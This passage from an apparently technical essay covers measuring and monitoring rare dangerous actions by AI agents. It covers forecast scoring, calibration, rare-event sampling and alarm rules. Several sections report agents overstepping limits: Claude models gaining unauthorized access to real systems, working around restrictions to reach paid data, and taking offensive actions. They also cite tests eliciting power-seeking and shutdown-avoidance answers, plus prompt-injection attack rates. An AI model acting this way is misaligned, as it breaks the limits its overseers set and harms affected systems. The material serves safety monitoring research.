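Likelihood also has practical problems. A predictor can assign an extremely narrow probability curve to a parked car's position, and Knittel and colleagues calculate that one such case can have an NLL as low as −710, enough to distort the average for a whole dataset. They therefore cap the density at the peak value of a curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. This limits how much easy cases can improve the score without reducing the penalty for outcomes the predictor considered unlikely. The score also depends on units. For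 positions in two dimensions, switching from meters to feet adds about 2.4 to the NLL of the same forecast.

If a predictor outputs only samples, the evaluator has to estimate a density from them before computing the likelihood. Mészáros (2026), in *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving*, warns that kernel density estimation, a popular method, tends to smooth separate modes together. Scoring can therefore blur a forecast whose modes were distinct. She instead sorts the samples into clusters and estimates each cluster's density separately.

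In her own comparison on that second dataset, a predictor called AutoBots had a closest-path error of 0.55 meters, while seven versions of her predictor had errors of 0.66 to 0.78 meters. Her versions did better on likelihood, with an NLL between −641 and −624, compared with about 1,830 for AutoBots.

For software agents, predicting labels such as "asked for access" and "deleted something" avoids the problems with units and density. The likelihood score is then cross-entropy, which is infinite if the predictor assigned zero probability to the label that occurred.

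### Calibration where it matters

A forecast can score well on calibration even if it misses a dangerous mode. *Calibrate* (2022) distinguishes confidence calibration, which checks only the most likely class, from classwise calibration, which checks the probability of every class. Suppose a forecast gives an agent a 95% chance of asking for access and a 5% chance of stopping, but the agent actually asks 95% of the time and deletes something the other 5%. The confidence calibration is perfect, and only the classwise check shows that the forecast gave deletion no chance.

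Even for a single class, ECE weights each bin by its number of cases, as *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) points out. Suppose 950 of 1,000 forecasts correctly give a deletion risk of zero, and the other 50 give 2% when the true risk is 20%. The ECE is only 0.009, although the forecast is a tenth of the true risk in every case where deletion is possible.

Predictors are often overconfident. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) trained predictors to estimate the chance that a camera-controlled robot would stay safe. Before recalibration, they typically gave too much probability to the outcome they favored, which understates the danger when that outcome is "safe." Recalibration consistently reduced the overconfidence, even in long-range forecasts.

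A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If one in ten cars goes straight at junctions, averaged over a whole city, then a predictor that gives a 10% chance of going straight at every junction is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the same forecast for a junction where every car turns as for one where every car goes straight.

### Who goes first

When two cars' paths cross, the most important thing to predict may be which car goes first. Hugenholtz and colleagues score this order directly. They track the direction from one car to the other and add up its changes. The sign of the total shows whether the cars rotate clockwise or counterclockwise around each other, which depends on which car yields.

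To test which orders are still possible, they keep both cars on their recorded paths and simulate one accelerating while the other brakes, then the reverse, within the limits of comfortable driving. An order is feasible if the simulated cars don't collide. They count mode collapse whenever a feasible order is missing from all the predicted futures, and they stop scoring once only one order is feasible.

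Only 351 of the 16,756 pairs of road users in their nuScenes data (2.1%) met their definition of a safety-critical interaction, and 41 of these were in the test set. They compared AgentFormer, a learned predictor that outputs five joint futures, with two baselines. The constant-velocity baseline keeps every car at its current speed and heading. The "oracle" baseline is given the route each car actually took, but not its speed, and is designed to cover every feasible order.

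| Predictor | Most probable future has the right order | Any future has the right order | Mode collapse | Joint minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 2.86 m |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 3.64 m |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 3.56 m |

Extending the cars' current motion gave the right order more often than AgentFormer's most probable future did, but it gave no alternative when it was wrong. AgentFormer had the lowest minADE but missed the true order in 10.7% of samples, while the oracle never missed it. The scores disagree partly because minADE covered every scene and the other scores covered only the critical pairs.

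Just before the order became inevitable, AgentFormer's most probable future still had the wrong order for four of the pairs (9.8%), and none of its five futures had the right order for two of them (4.9%). These counts are too small to give a precise failure rate.

The 70% collapse rate counts every feasible order that the forecasts left out, regardless of how likely or harmful it was, so it is not a failure rate either. It rose close to the interaction, when the alternative order had usually become unlikely. But it can expose an omission before anything goes wrong. For a software agent, a team could similarly list the harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow at each step and check whether the forecasts ever include them.

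### Two recalls

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi unit, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car's software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

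On December 11 of the same year, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backward and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, says the company's software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of vehicles towed this way.

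These look like confident wrong forecasts in rare situations, not mode-averaging. Averaging "the bus drives on" and "the bus brakes" would have predicted a bus that slows somewhat, but Cruise describes a forecast in which the bus kept moving forward. Neither filing gives the probabilities the software assigned, so we can only infer the confidence from how the cars behaved. The inference is weaker for Waymo, whose filing doesn't describe the motion the software predicted. But two collisions with the same truck suggest an error that recurs whenever the situation does, and every car with the same software shares it.

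Such errors would barely change an average over ordinary driving. A 30-meter error in one case out of 100,000 adds 0.3 millimeters. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) partly addresses this in the Waymo benchmark by scoring different path shapes separately, such as left turns and U-turns, and then averaging the results, so that common straight driving doesn't dominate the score. But a bus that brakes follows an ordinary straight path, so scoring by shape would not separate it from other straight driving, and the test set needs a category for articulated vehicles.

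When nobody has labeled the situations, an easier check is the average minFDE over the worst 20% of cases, as in *GContextFormer* (2025). That group is still too broad to reveal rare failures. If 1% of cases have a 30-meter error and the rest have none, the worst-20% average is only 1.5 meters.

### A test list for monitors

A team choosing a predictor for a monitor should report at least these four results:

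1. Recall for each mode, meaning the share of cases with that outcome in which the forecast included it. The turn-only predictor is right for 90% of cars, but its recall is 100% for turning and 0% for going straight.
2. Recall on the dangerous mode at the monitor's actual alarm threshold. If the alarm goes off at 2%, a forecast that gave deletion a 0.5% chance counts as a miss. The team should also report the number of false alarms, because a predictor that always lists deletion has perfect recall, and the number of dangerous cases. A monitor that catches all 30 deletions in a test could still miss almost 10% of them in use.
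3. Calibration of the dangerous mode's probability, especially near the alarm threshold. For a software agent, the team can compare the stated probability with the frequency in repeated runs from the same saved state.
4. Each of these results broken down by situation, with the number of cases in each. For a car, the situations should include articulated and towed vehicles, and for a software agent, permission errors and ambiguous instructions.

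## Estimating the probability of a rare dangerous action

A team can check a forecast against repeated runs from the same saved state only if the dangerous action happens often enough to count. If an agent deletes something after 1% of permission errors, the chance that 100 runs contain no deletion is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

### How many runs it takes

If a mode has probability $p$ in each run, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent runs is

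$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

About 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a mode that occurs in 1% of runs. By the same calculation, if $n$ runs contain no deletion, the deletion rate is probably below about $3/n$, since a higher rate would have produced at least one deletion more than 95% of the time. A test of 300 runs with no deletions is therefore still consistent with a rate just under 1%.

Measuring the rate takes far more runs than seeing the mode once. Three deletions in 300 runs give an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which is too wide for a monitor that should raise an alarm at 1%. As a fraction of the true probability, the standard error is

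$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

so cutting it to 10% takes about $100/p$ runs. That means 10,000 runs for a 1% mode. For a one-in-a-billion event it means about $10^{11}$ runs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out.

An agent can easily run far more often in deployment than in testing. If it does something dangerous once in a million runs and its users start a million runs a day, it will do so once a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one case on any given day. To show before deployment that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million test runs with no dangerous action.

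### Incidents and denominators

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed real cases in October 2026. OpenAI's four new incidents involved financial, medical and government data. The company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A week before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

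These cases show that rare modes occur in practice, but estimating their rate also requires the number of runs in which they could have occurred. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity by September 26. Without the number of runs, that count is consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

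The estimated rate of a rare dangerous action depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe, so the rate became four in 481 million, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because most of the 481 million runs gave Claude no similar opportunity. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

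All four incidents also came from tests built by one partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Runs that share a cause like this are not independent, so the formulas above do not apply to them directly.

### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much risk can be missed by checking a single answer. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around refusals. They collected one answer per request by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had another model judge which were harmful.

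| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding follows a single path, so it leaves out unlikely behavior, as does a forecast of only the most likely future. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with over 1,000 it gave harmful answers to more.

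With this many samples, even a low error rate in the judge matters. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's actual error rate was much lower. If the judge wrongly flags answers about equally often for every model, these errors can account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

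The wording of a request can matter more than the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A rate measured with one wording may therefore poorly predict how an agent handles the same job described differently.

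### Importance sampling

No test of 10,000 answers can measure a chance of one in eight million. Angell and colleagues estimated it with importance sampling, which draws samples from a different model, called the proposal, that is likelier to show the behavior. It then corrects for the difference. If the original model produces run $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)$ and the proposal produces it with probability $q(\tau)$, the estimate from $k$ runs of the proposal is

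$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}\,h(\tau_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful run and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the run's weight.

Suppose that an agent deletes a volume in one ordinary run out of 10,000 and in half of the runs sampled from the proposal. 500 ordinary runs would contain no deletions 95% of the time. 500 runs from the proposal would contain about 250 deletions, each with a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. These weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the true probability of a deletion in an ordinary run.

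Angell and colleagues modified copies of the models to make harmful answers more likely, then used these copies as proposals. Estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. For these behaviors, it saved the most samples when the behavior was rarest.

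These checks do not cover very rare events. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. The estimate of one in eight million therefore has no independent check. The high estimates are better supported, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

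### When the proposal misses a route

Importance sampling can badly underestimate a risk when harm can happen in several ways. Suppose nine in ten of the agent's deletions happen through a cleanup script and the rest through a direct command. Under the proposal distribution, the agent issues the direct command in half of its runs but uses the script in only one run in a million. A test of 500 runs will almost always contain about 250 direct deletions and no script deletions, and the estimate will be about 0.00001, a tenth of the true risk.

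A script deletion appears in about one test out of 2,000. Its weight is $0.00009/0.000001=90$, and the estimate jumps to 18%. The average estimate over a great many tests is correct, but a team that runs one test will almost certainly get a number ten times too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It resembles mode collapse, except that the lost mode is missing from the proposal instead of the forecast. They break down the variance of the estimate as

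$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)=\frac{P^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $P$ is the true probability of harm and $r$ is the probability of harm under the proposal. The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful runs differs from the original model's, and is zero if they match. In the deletion example, half of the proposal's runs end in a deletion ($r = 0.5$), but $\chi^2$ is about 405,000, so the standard error is 40 times the true probability. With 500 ordinary runs it would be only 4.5 times the true probability, so this proposal is much worse than none.

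A team could not detect the problem from the weights in a single test. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, falls when some weights are much larger than others, but here all 250 direct deletions have the same weight, so the diagnostic looks perfect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues use it to tune their method and warn that it cannot certify routes that nobody has observed. A team can lower the risk by listing the known routes, building a proposal for each and adding up the results, but this does not cover unknown routes.

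*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports under-coverage when the definition of harm changed after sampling. Two methods that use proposals estimated how often a small model's stories would exceed a toxicity threshold, and both came within 8% of a reference count. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the same samples, both estimates were about 60% too low. A team that tests an agent for deletions and later adds "took another credential" to its list of harms should expect the same problem, and should sample again.

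With good coverage, importance sampling can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested over 300 events in two small models, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For their main set of events below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to build the proposals. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a hundred million, but not to set a fine threshold.

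They could check such small probabilities because most of the events were very simple, such as whether a certain token $v$ appears in an output of at most 50 tokens. At every step, the model assigns a probability to that token even when it picks another. The probability of the event is the average, over ordinary runs, of

$$\sum_{\ell}p(v\mid y_{<\ell}),$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before step $\ell$ and the sum stops when $v$ first appears.

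A monitor's designer could use this formula if the dangerous action is one recognizable tool call and the model's token probabilities are available. Suppose that after a permission error the model always assigns a 0.1% probability to the delete tool's name. A sample of 100 runs would contain no deletions about 90% of the time, but the recorded probabilities give the 0.1% immediately. The formula helps less if the agent deletes things only after another rare step, because most runs never reach the point where a deletion becomes likely.

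### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting estimates a rare event as a chain of more common ones. It needs a score $s$ for how close a run has come to harm and a series of rising levels $L_1<\dots<L_K$, where reaching the last level means that the harm has happened. Then

$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

If there are six levels and a run has a 10% chance of reaching each one once it has reached the one before, the event has a one-in-a-million chance. A sampler might start with 1,000 runs, keep those that reach the first level, copy them until there are 1,000 again, vary the copies and move on to the next level. This would take several thousand runs instead of several million.

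In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested splitting on tiny models with one to four layers. They estimated how often a random text would make a chosen token the model's top prediction, so the randomness came from the input rather than from repeated runs. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no suitable text and estimated the probability as exactly zero.

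Splitting came closer to the truth on average than a third method, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but it scored worse when underestimates counted more. Parulekar and Liu suggest the third method for audits of catastrophic risk and splitting where false alarms are a serious problem. Splitting's worst underestimates occurred because it assumed a simple distribution for the model's internal states that fit poorly in the tails.

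Weighted-ensemble sampling applies a similar idea to a model's own unfinished runs. In the version by Liu and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Start $N$ copies of the run, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Let every copy continue for a while.
3. Group the copies by how likely they seem to end in harm.
4. Copy or drop runs within each group until all groups are about the same size, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
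5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until shortly before the end, let the runs finish, and add up the weights of those that ended in harm.

Suppose 100 copies of an agent continue from a permission error. After one sentence, 90 are asking for access or reporting the failure, and 10 are looking for another way in. The sampler changes the split to 50 runs in each group and gives each run a weight of $0.9/50=0.018$ in the first group and $0.1/50=0.002$ in the second. If five runs in the second group and none in the first delete something, the estimated probability of a deletion is $5\times0.002$, or 1%. This estimate is based on five deletions, whereas 100 ordinary runs would have produced one on average.

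The estimate is right on average for any grouping. The original model writes all of the text, so there is no proposal that could leave out a route, and no run can get a weight of 90. But a finite number of copies can still miss a route, and a bad grouping wastes most of them.

Liu and colleagues showed how much a bad grouping can worsen estimates, using a toxic story that a 33-million-parameter model writes about once in 80,000 attempts. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero, and the method was about a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished story was also worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words seldom show whether a story will become toxic. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal representations at first and by toxicity later. Only 3% of its estimates were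 zero, and it was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

A factor of two is a modest gain, and the standard deviation of the best version's estimates was still larger than the probability itself. Liu and colleagues also report that its average estimate was 4% off, compared with 10% and 35% for the two methods that use proposals. These errors don't reliably rank the methods, because the reference count is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million and is therefore uncertain by almost 30%.

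The method also did well on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In three categories, its average estimates from 1,024 samples were 14% to 26% off, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These harmful answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method estimates much rarer ones.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

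A deployed model receives far more inputs than any test contains, and a few of the riskiest may account for most of the danger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how risky the worst input will be from a much smaller sample. For each test input, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the behavior and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

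$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$. The worst of $n$ inputs should lie roughly where this share is $1/n$, so its score is

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},$$

and its probability is $\exp(-e^{-\psi(n)})$. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, predicts a straight line like this for many distributions.

Along the line, the exponent of the worst probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 inputs has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 inputs and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. The behavior would almost certainly never appear in the test of 1,000 inputs, but in a deployment with 100,000, one input would trigger it in one attempt out of ten.

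Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which understates the chance of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time.

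The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all of the scores. Like the bell curves fitted to drivers' positions, this curve follows the ordinary cases and describes the rare ones poorly.

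In a test closer to agent behavior, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some answers involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test sample had pushed the probability above 0.5, which is when a team most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does with real tools.

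The forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, so a new tool or a new group of users could invalidate them. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. The line also depends on just ten inputs, and a different sample could change its slope considerably.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without fitting a line. They used the estimated probabilities for 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most of the held-out requests were new versions of requests already in the sample. Their method also cannot predict a probability higher than any in the sample, as the fitted line is meant to do.

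### Agents with tools

None of these experiments used an agent that takes many steps with real tools. The sample-size formulas still hold for such agents if the runs are independent. The sampling methods are harder to use when runs are long, environments are expensive, or actions have irreversible effects.

Importance sampling suffers most from long runs. Angell and colleagues extend their formula to conversations by multiplying the weights of all the model's turns:

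$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t\mid\text{history})}{q(x_t\mid\text{history})}.$$

The probabilities of the environment's replies cancel out of the weight if they are the same for both models. But small differences between the models multiply with each token. If the original model gives each token in a 1,000-token run a probability 2% higher than the proposal does, the weight is $1.02^{1000}$, or about 400 million. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens. The method also requires token probabilities from both models, which a team may be unable to get if it rents its model from another company.

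Splitting probably transfers best, because a team can estimate the probability of part of the chain from its own logs. Suppose that permission errors occur in 2% of real jobs, and that restarts from saved errors end in a deletion 1% of the time. The risk of a deletion through this route is then $0.02\times0.01$, or one job in 5,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such deletion, the team would need about 15,000 runs from the start of the job, but only about 300 from the permission error. The saved errors should come from many jobs with different histories. The product covers only deletions that follow a permission error, so the team has to repeat the work for every other route.

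Weighted-ensemble sampling needs no second model. Any way of grouping the runs gives the right answer on average, so a team without access to the model's internals could group them by their visible actions. But every copy of a half-finished run needs its own full saved state, and if each copy takes minutes to set up, a twofold gain in efficiency may not justify the extra work.

Nobody can copy or restore a sent email, a completed payment or a stranger's website, so tests of such actions need simulated services. The resulting estimate describes the agent's behavior in the simulation, and the agent may act differently with real services if it can tell the two apart. In the cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described a simulation although the targets were real. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took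 offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm. Results may differ for other agents and tasks, so a team should vary the cues about whether the setting is real in its own saved states and compare the rates of dangerous actions.

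## Turning several futures into an alarm

A monitor that has a probability and a harm score for each of several possible futures still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose an agent is clearing old files off a company's server. It has a 95% chance of finishing without harm, a 4% chance of breaking a minor rule, such as leaving a temporary file in a shared folder (harm score 5), and a 1% chance of deleting the company's only backup (harm score 1,000).

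### Five alarm rules

If future $k$ has probability $p_k$ and harm $h_k$, five common rules give these results:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of the most likely future | $h_{k^*}$, where $k^*=\arg\max_k p_k$ | 0 |
| Expected harm | $\sum_k p_k h_k$ | 10.2 |
| Violation probability | $\sum_{k:\,h_k>0} p_k$ | 5% |
| Worst future above a probability floor $\epsilon$ | $\max\{h_k : p_k\ge\epsilon\}$ | 1,000 (floor of 1% or lower) |
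| Conditional value at risk, worst share $\alpha$ | $\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$ | 204 (worst 5%) |

All five score each future before combining anything, so none of them averages the futures themselves. In the last formula, $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ (value at risk) is the smallest harm that the agent has at most a probability $u$ of exceeding. To work out the conditional value at risk by hand, start with the worst future, work down until the probabilities add up to the chosen share, and average the harm:

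$$\frac{0.01\times1000+0.04\times5}{0.05}=204.$$

If the agent deleted the backup in 49% of runs and did no harm in the other 51%, the harm of the most likely future would still be 0. Looking only at the most likely future can help a person predict what the agent will probably do next, but it is useless as an alarm for rare harm.

Expected harm works well for losses that a company can absorb many times, because over many runs the average loss will be roughly the expected one. It works much less well for a loss that can happen only once. If each run has a 1% chance of destroying the company's backup, the chance of losing it within 100 runs is 63%, and the harmless runs don't make up for that loss. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) raise a similar objection when they ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average.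 A team can raise the harm score of a disaster until the average is high enough to trigger an alarm, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking" and can make a robot behave irrationally.

Violation probability, the basis of Wang and Wei's monitor, suits a rule that the agent either keeps or breaks, but it doesn't reflect how severe a violation is. If every violation were a deleted backup, the violation probability would still be 5%, although the expected harm would be 50. Reporting the probabilities separately, 4% for the minor rule and 1% for the backup, avoids this problem.

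Using the worst future whose probability meets a floor works well for a short list of catastrophes when stopping the agent does little harm. The result depends heavily on the floor, and a floor of 2% lowers it from 1,000 to 5. The monitor also has to add the probabilities of futures with the same consequence before applying the floor. Otherwise, a 1% floor would remove two ways of deleting the backup that each have a probability of 0.5%.

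Without a probability floor, the alarm would sound almost constantly, because an agent with permission to delete files nearly always has some conceivable future in which it deletes the wrong one. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Robotics researchers call a milder version the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot that guards against every possible movement of a crowd finds no acceptable path.

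### Measuring the tail

Conditional value at risk lies between expected harm and the worst case, and it becomes more cautious as it averages over a smaller share of the worst futures. In the backup example it is 10.2 for all the futures together, 102 for the worst 10%, 204 for the worst 5% and 1,000 for the worst 1%. It suits harms that vary widely in severity, provided that the sizes of the scores are meaningful. Majumdar and Pavone suggest expressing costs in money, so that the risk is the deposit a regulator might demand before letting the robot operate.

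They list six conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet. Expected cost, worst case and conditional value at risk meet all six, but some popular alternatives do not. One condition is that a robot cannot count as riskier than another if its cost is no higher in any situation. Adding the variance to the mean, a common way to penalize uncertainty, breaks this condition. In their example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never costs more and sometimes costs less, but the mean plus the variance rates it as riskier, at 3.75 compared with 3.44 for the second.

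Value at risk alone is also a poor alarm, because it measures where the tail of bad outcomes begins but not how bad those outcomes are. In the backup example, it is only 5 at the 1% level. Majumdar and Pavone give a case in which value at risk at the 30% level is lower for an option with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion than for one that never costs more than 3.

Conditional value at risk needs accurate probabilities for rare futures. If the predictor gives the deletion a 0.1% chance instead of 1% and adds the difference to the harmless future, the average over the worst 5% falls from 204 to 24. Estimating this average from a few samples is also unreliable. With 20 sampled futures, the worst 5% is a single sample. The samples have an 18% chance of including a deletion, which makes the estimate 1,000. Otherwise the estimate is 5 or 0.

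*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to language-model agents. For each proposed action, the system samples several possible outputs, gives each a risk score, and averages the highest scores, with extra weight on the very worst. It then compares this average with the remaining risk budget, which all steps share. If the average is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, the action goes ahead but the run then stops. If the average is higher, the system rejects the action, returns to the earlier state and tries another. After repeated failures, it gives a fixed safe reply.

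Pan and colleagues also replaced the tail measure with a plain average. The success rate of attacks that put hostile instructions into the agent's prompt rose from 48.4% to 77.75% with GPT-5.2 and from 40.35% to 71.75% with GPT-4o. These increases probably overstate the effect of averaging, because the same attacks succeeded only 69.8% and 55.5% of the time with no defense. An average that misses rare harm should weaken the defense, but it is hard to see why it would make the agent easier to attack than an undefended one. Something else about the modified system may also have changed.

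Rechecking the tail at every step can produce contradictory alarms. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take either of two routes. On the first, it has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100 and otherwise causes none. On the second, it always causes a harm of 50. The worst 20% of futures average 50 on either route, but 62.5 from the starting point, because there they combine the first route's harms of 100 with the second route's harms of 50. A monitor with a threshold of 55 would raise an alarm at the start and withdraw it after the next step, whichever route the agent took.

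Majumdar and Pavone recommend working backward instead, applying the measure to the last step, then to the step before it, and so on. In this example, the result is 50 at every point. But a tail of tails is much harder to explain to whoever has to set the threshold.

### Harm that can be undone

A single harm score hides whether anyone can repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of agent action, each with a default policy:

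| Class | Can the change be undone? | Default |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Only with outside help or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action belongs in class R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message therefore doesn't make posting it reversible, because people may have already read it.

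Undoing an agent's edit can cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they erased a colleague's later edits in all eight tests that included them. Merging the versions kept the later edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

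Assigning the classes also takes judgment. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of their draft labels with an AI system's help and agreed with 75. Of the other 73, the author moved 67 to a higher class.

Making an action reversible can be a better response than watching it more closely. Suppose the monitor copies the company's backup before the agent starts, and having to restore from the copy would score 20 for harm. The expected harm drops from 10.2 to 0.4 and the conditional value at risk from 204 to 8, even though the agent is just as likely to delete the original. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, unlike the backups in the PocketOS incident.

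*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, takes such a snapshot before any destructive action. It recommends human approval for sending emails and calling outside services, where a snapshot doesn't help. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement in which developers label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an action labeled "always", runs those labeled "never" automatically, and has a language model decide whether those labeled "maybe" need approval.

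For most agents, two separate alarms are probably better than one combined score. The alarm for reversible harm can reasonably be based on expected harm. The other should go off when the total probability of all futures that end in irreversible harm exceeds a limit.

### Why most alarms are false

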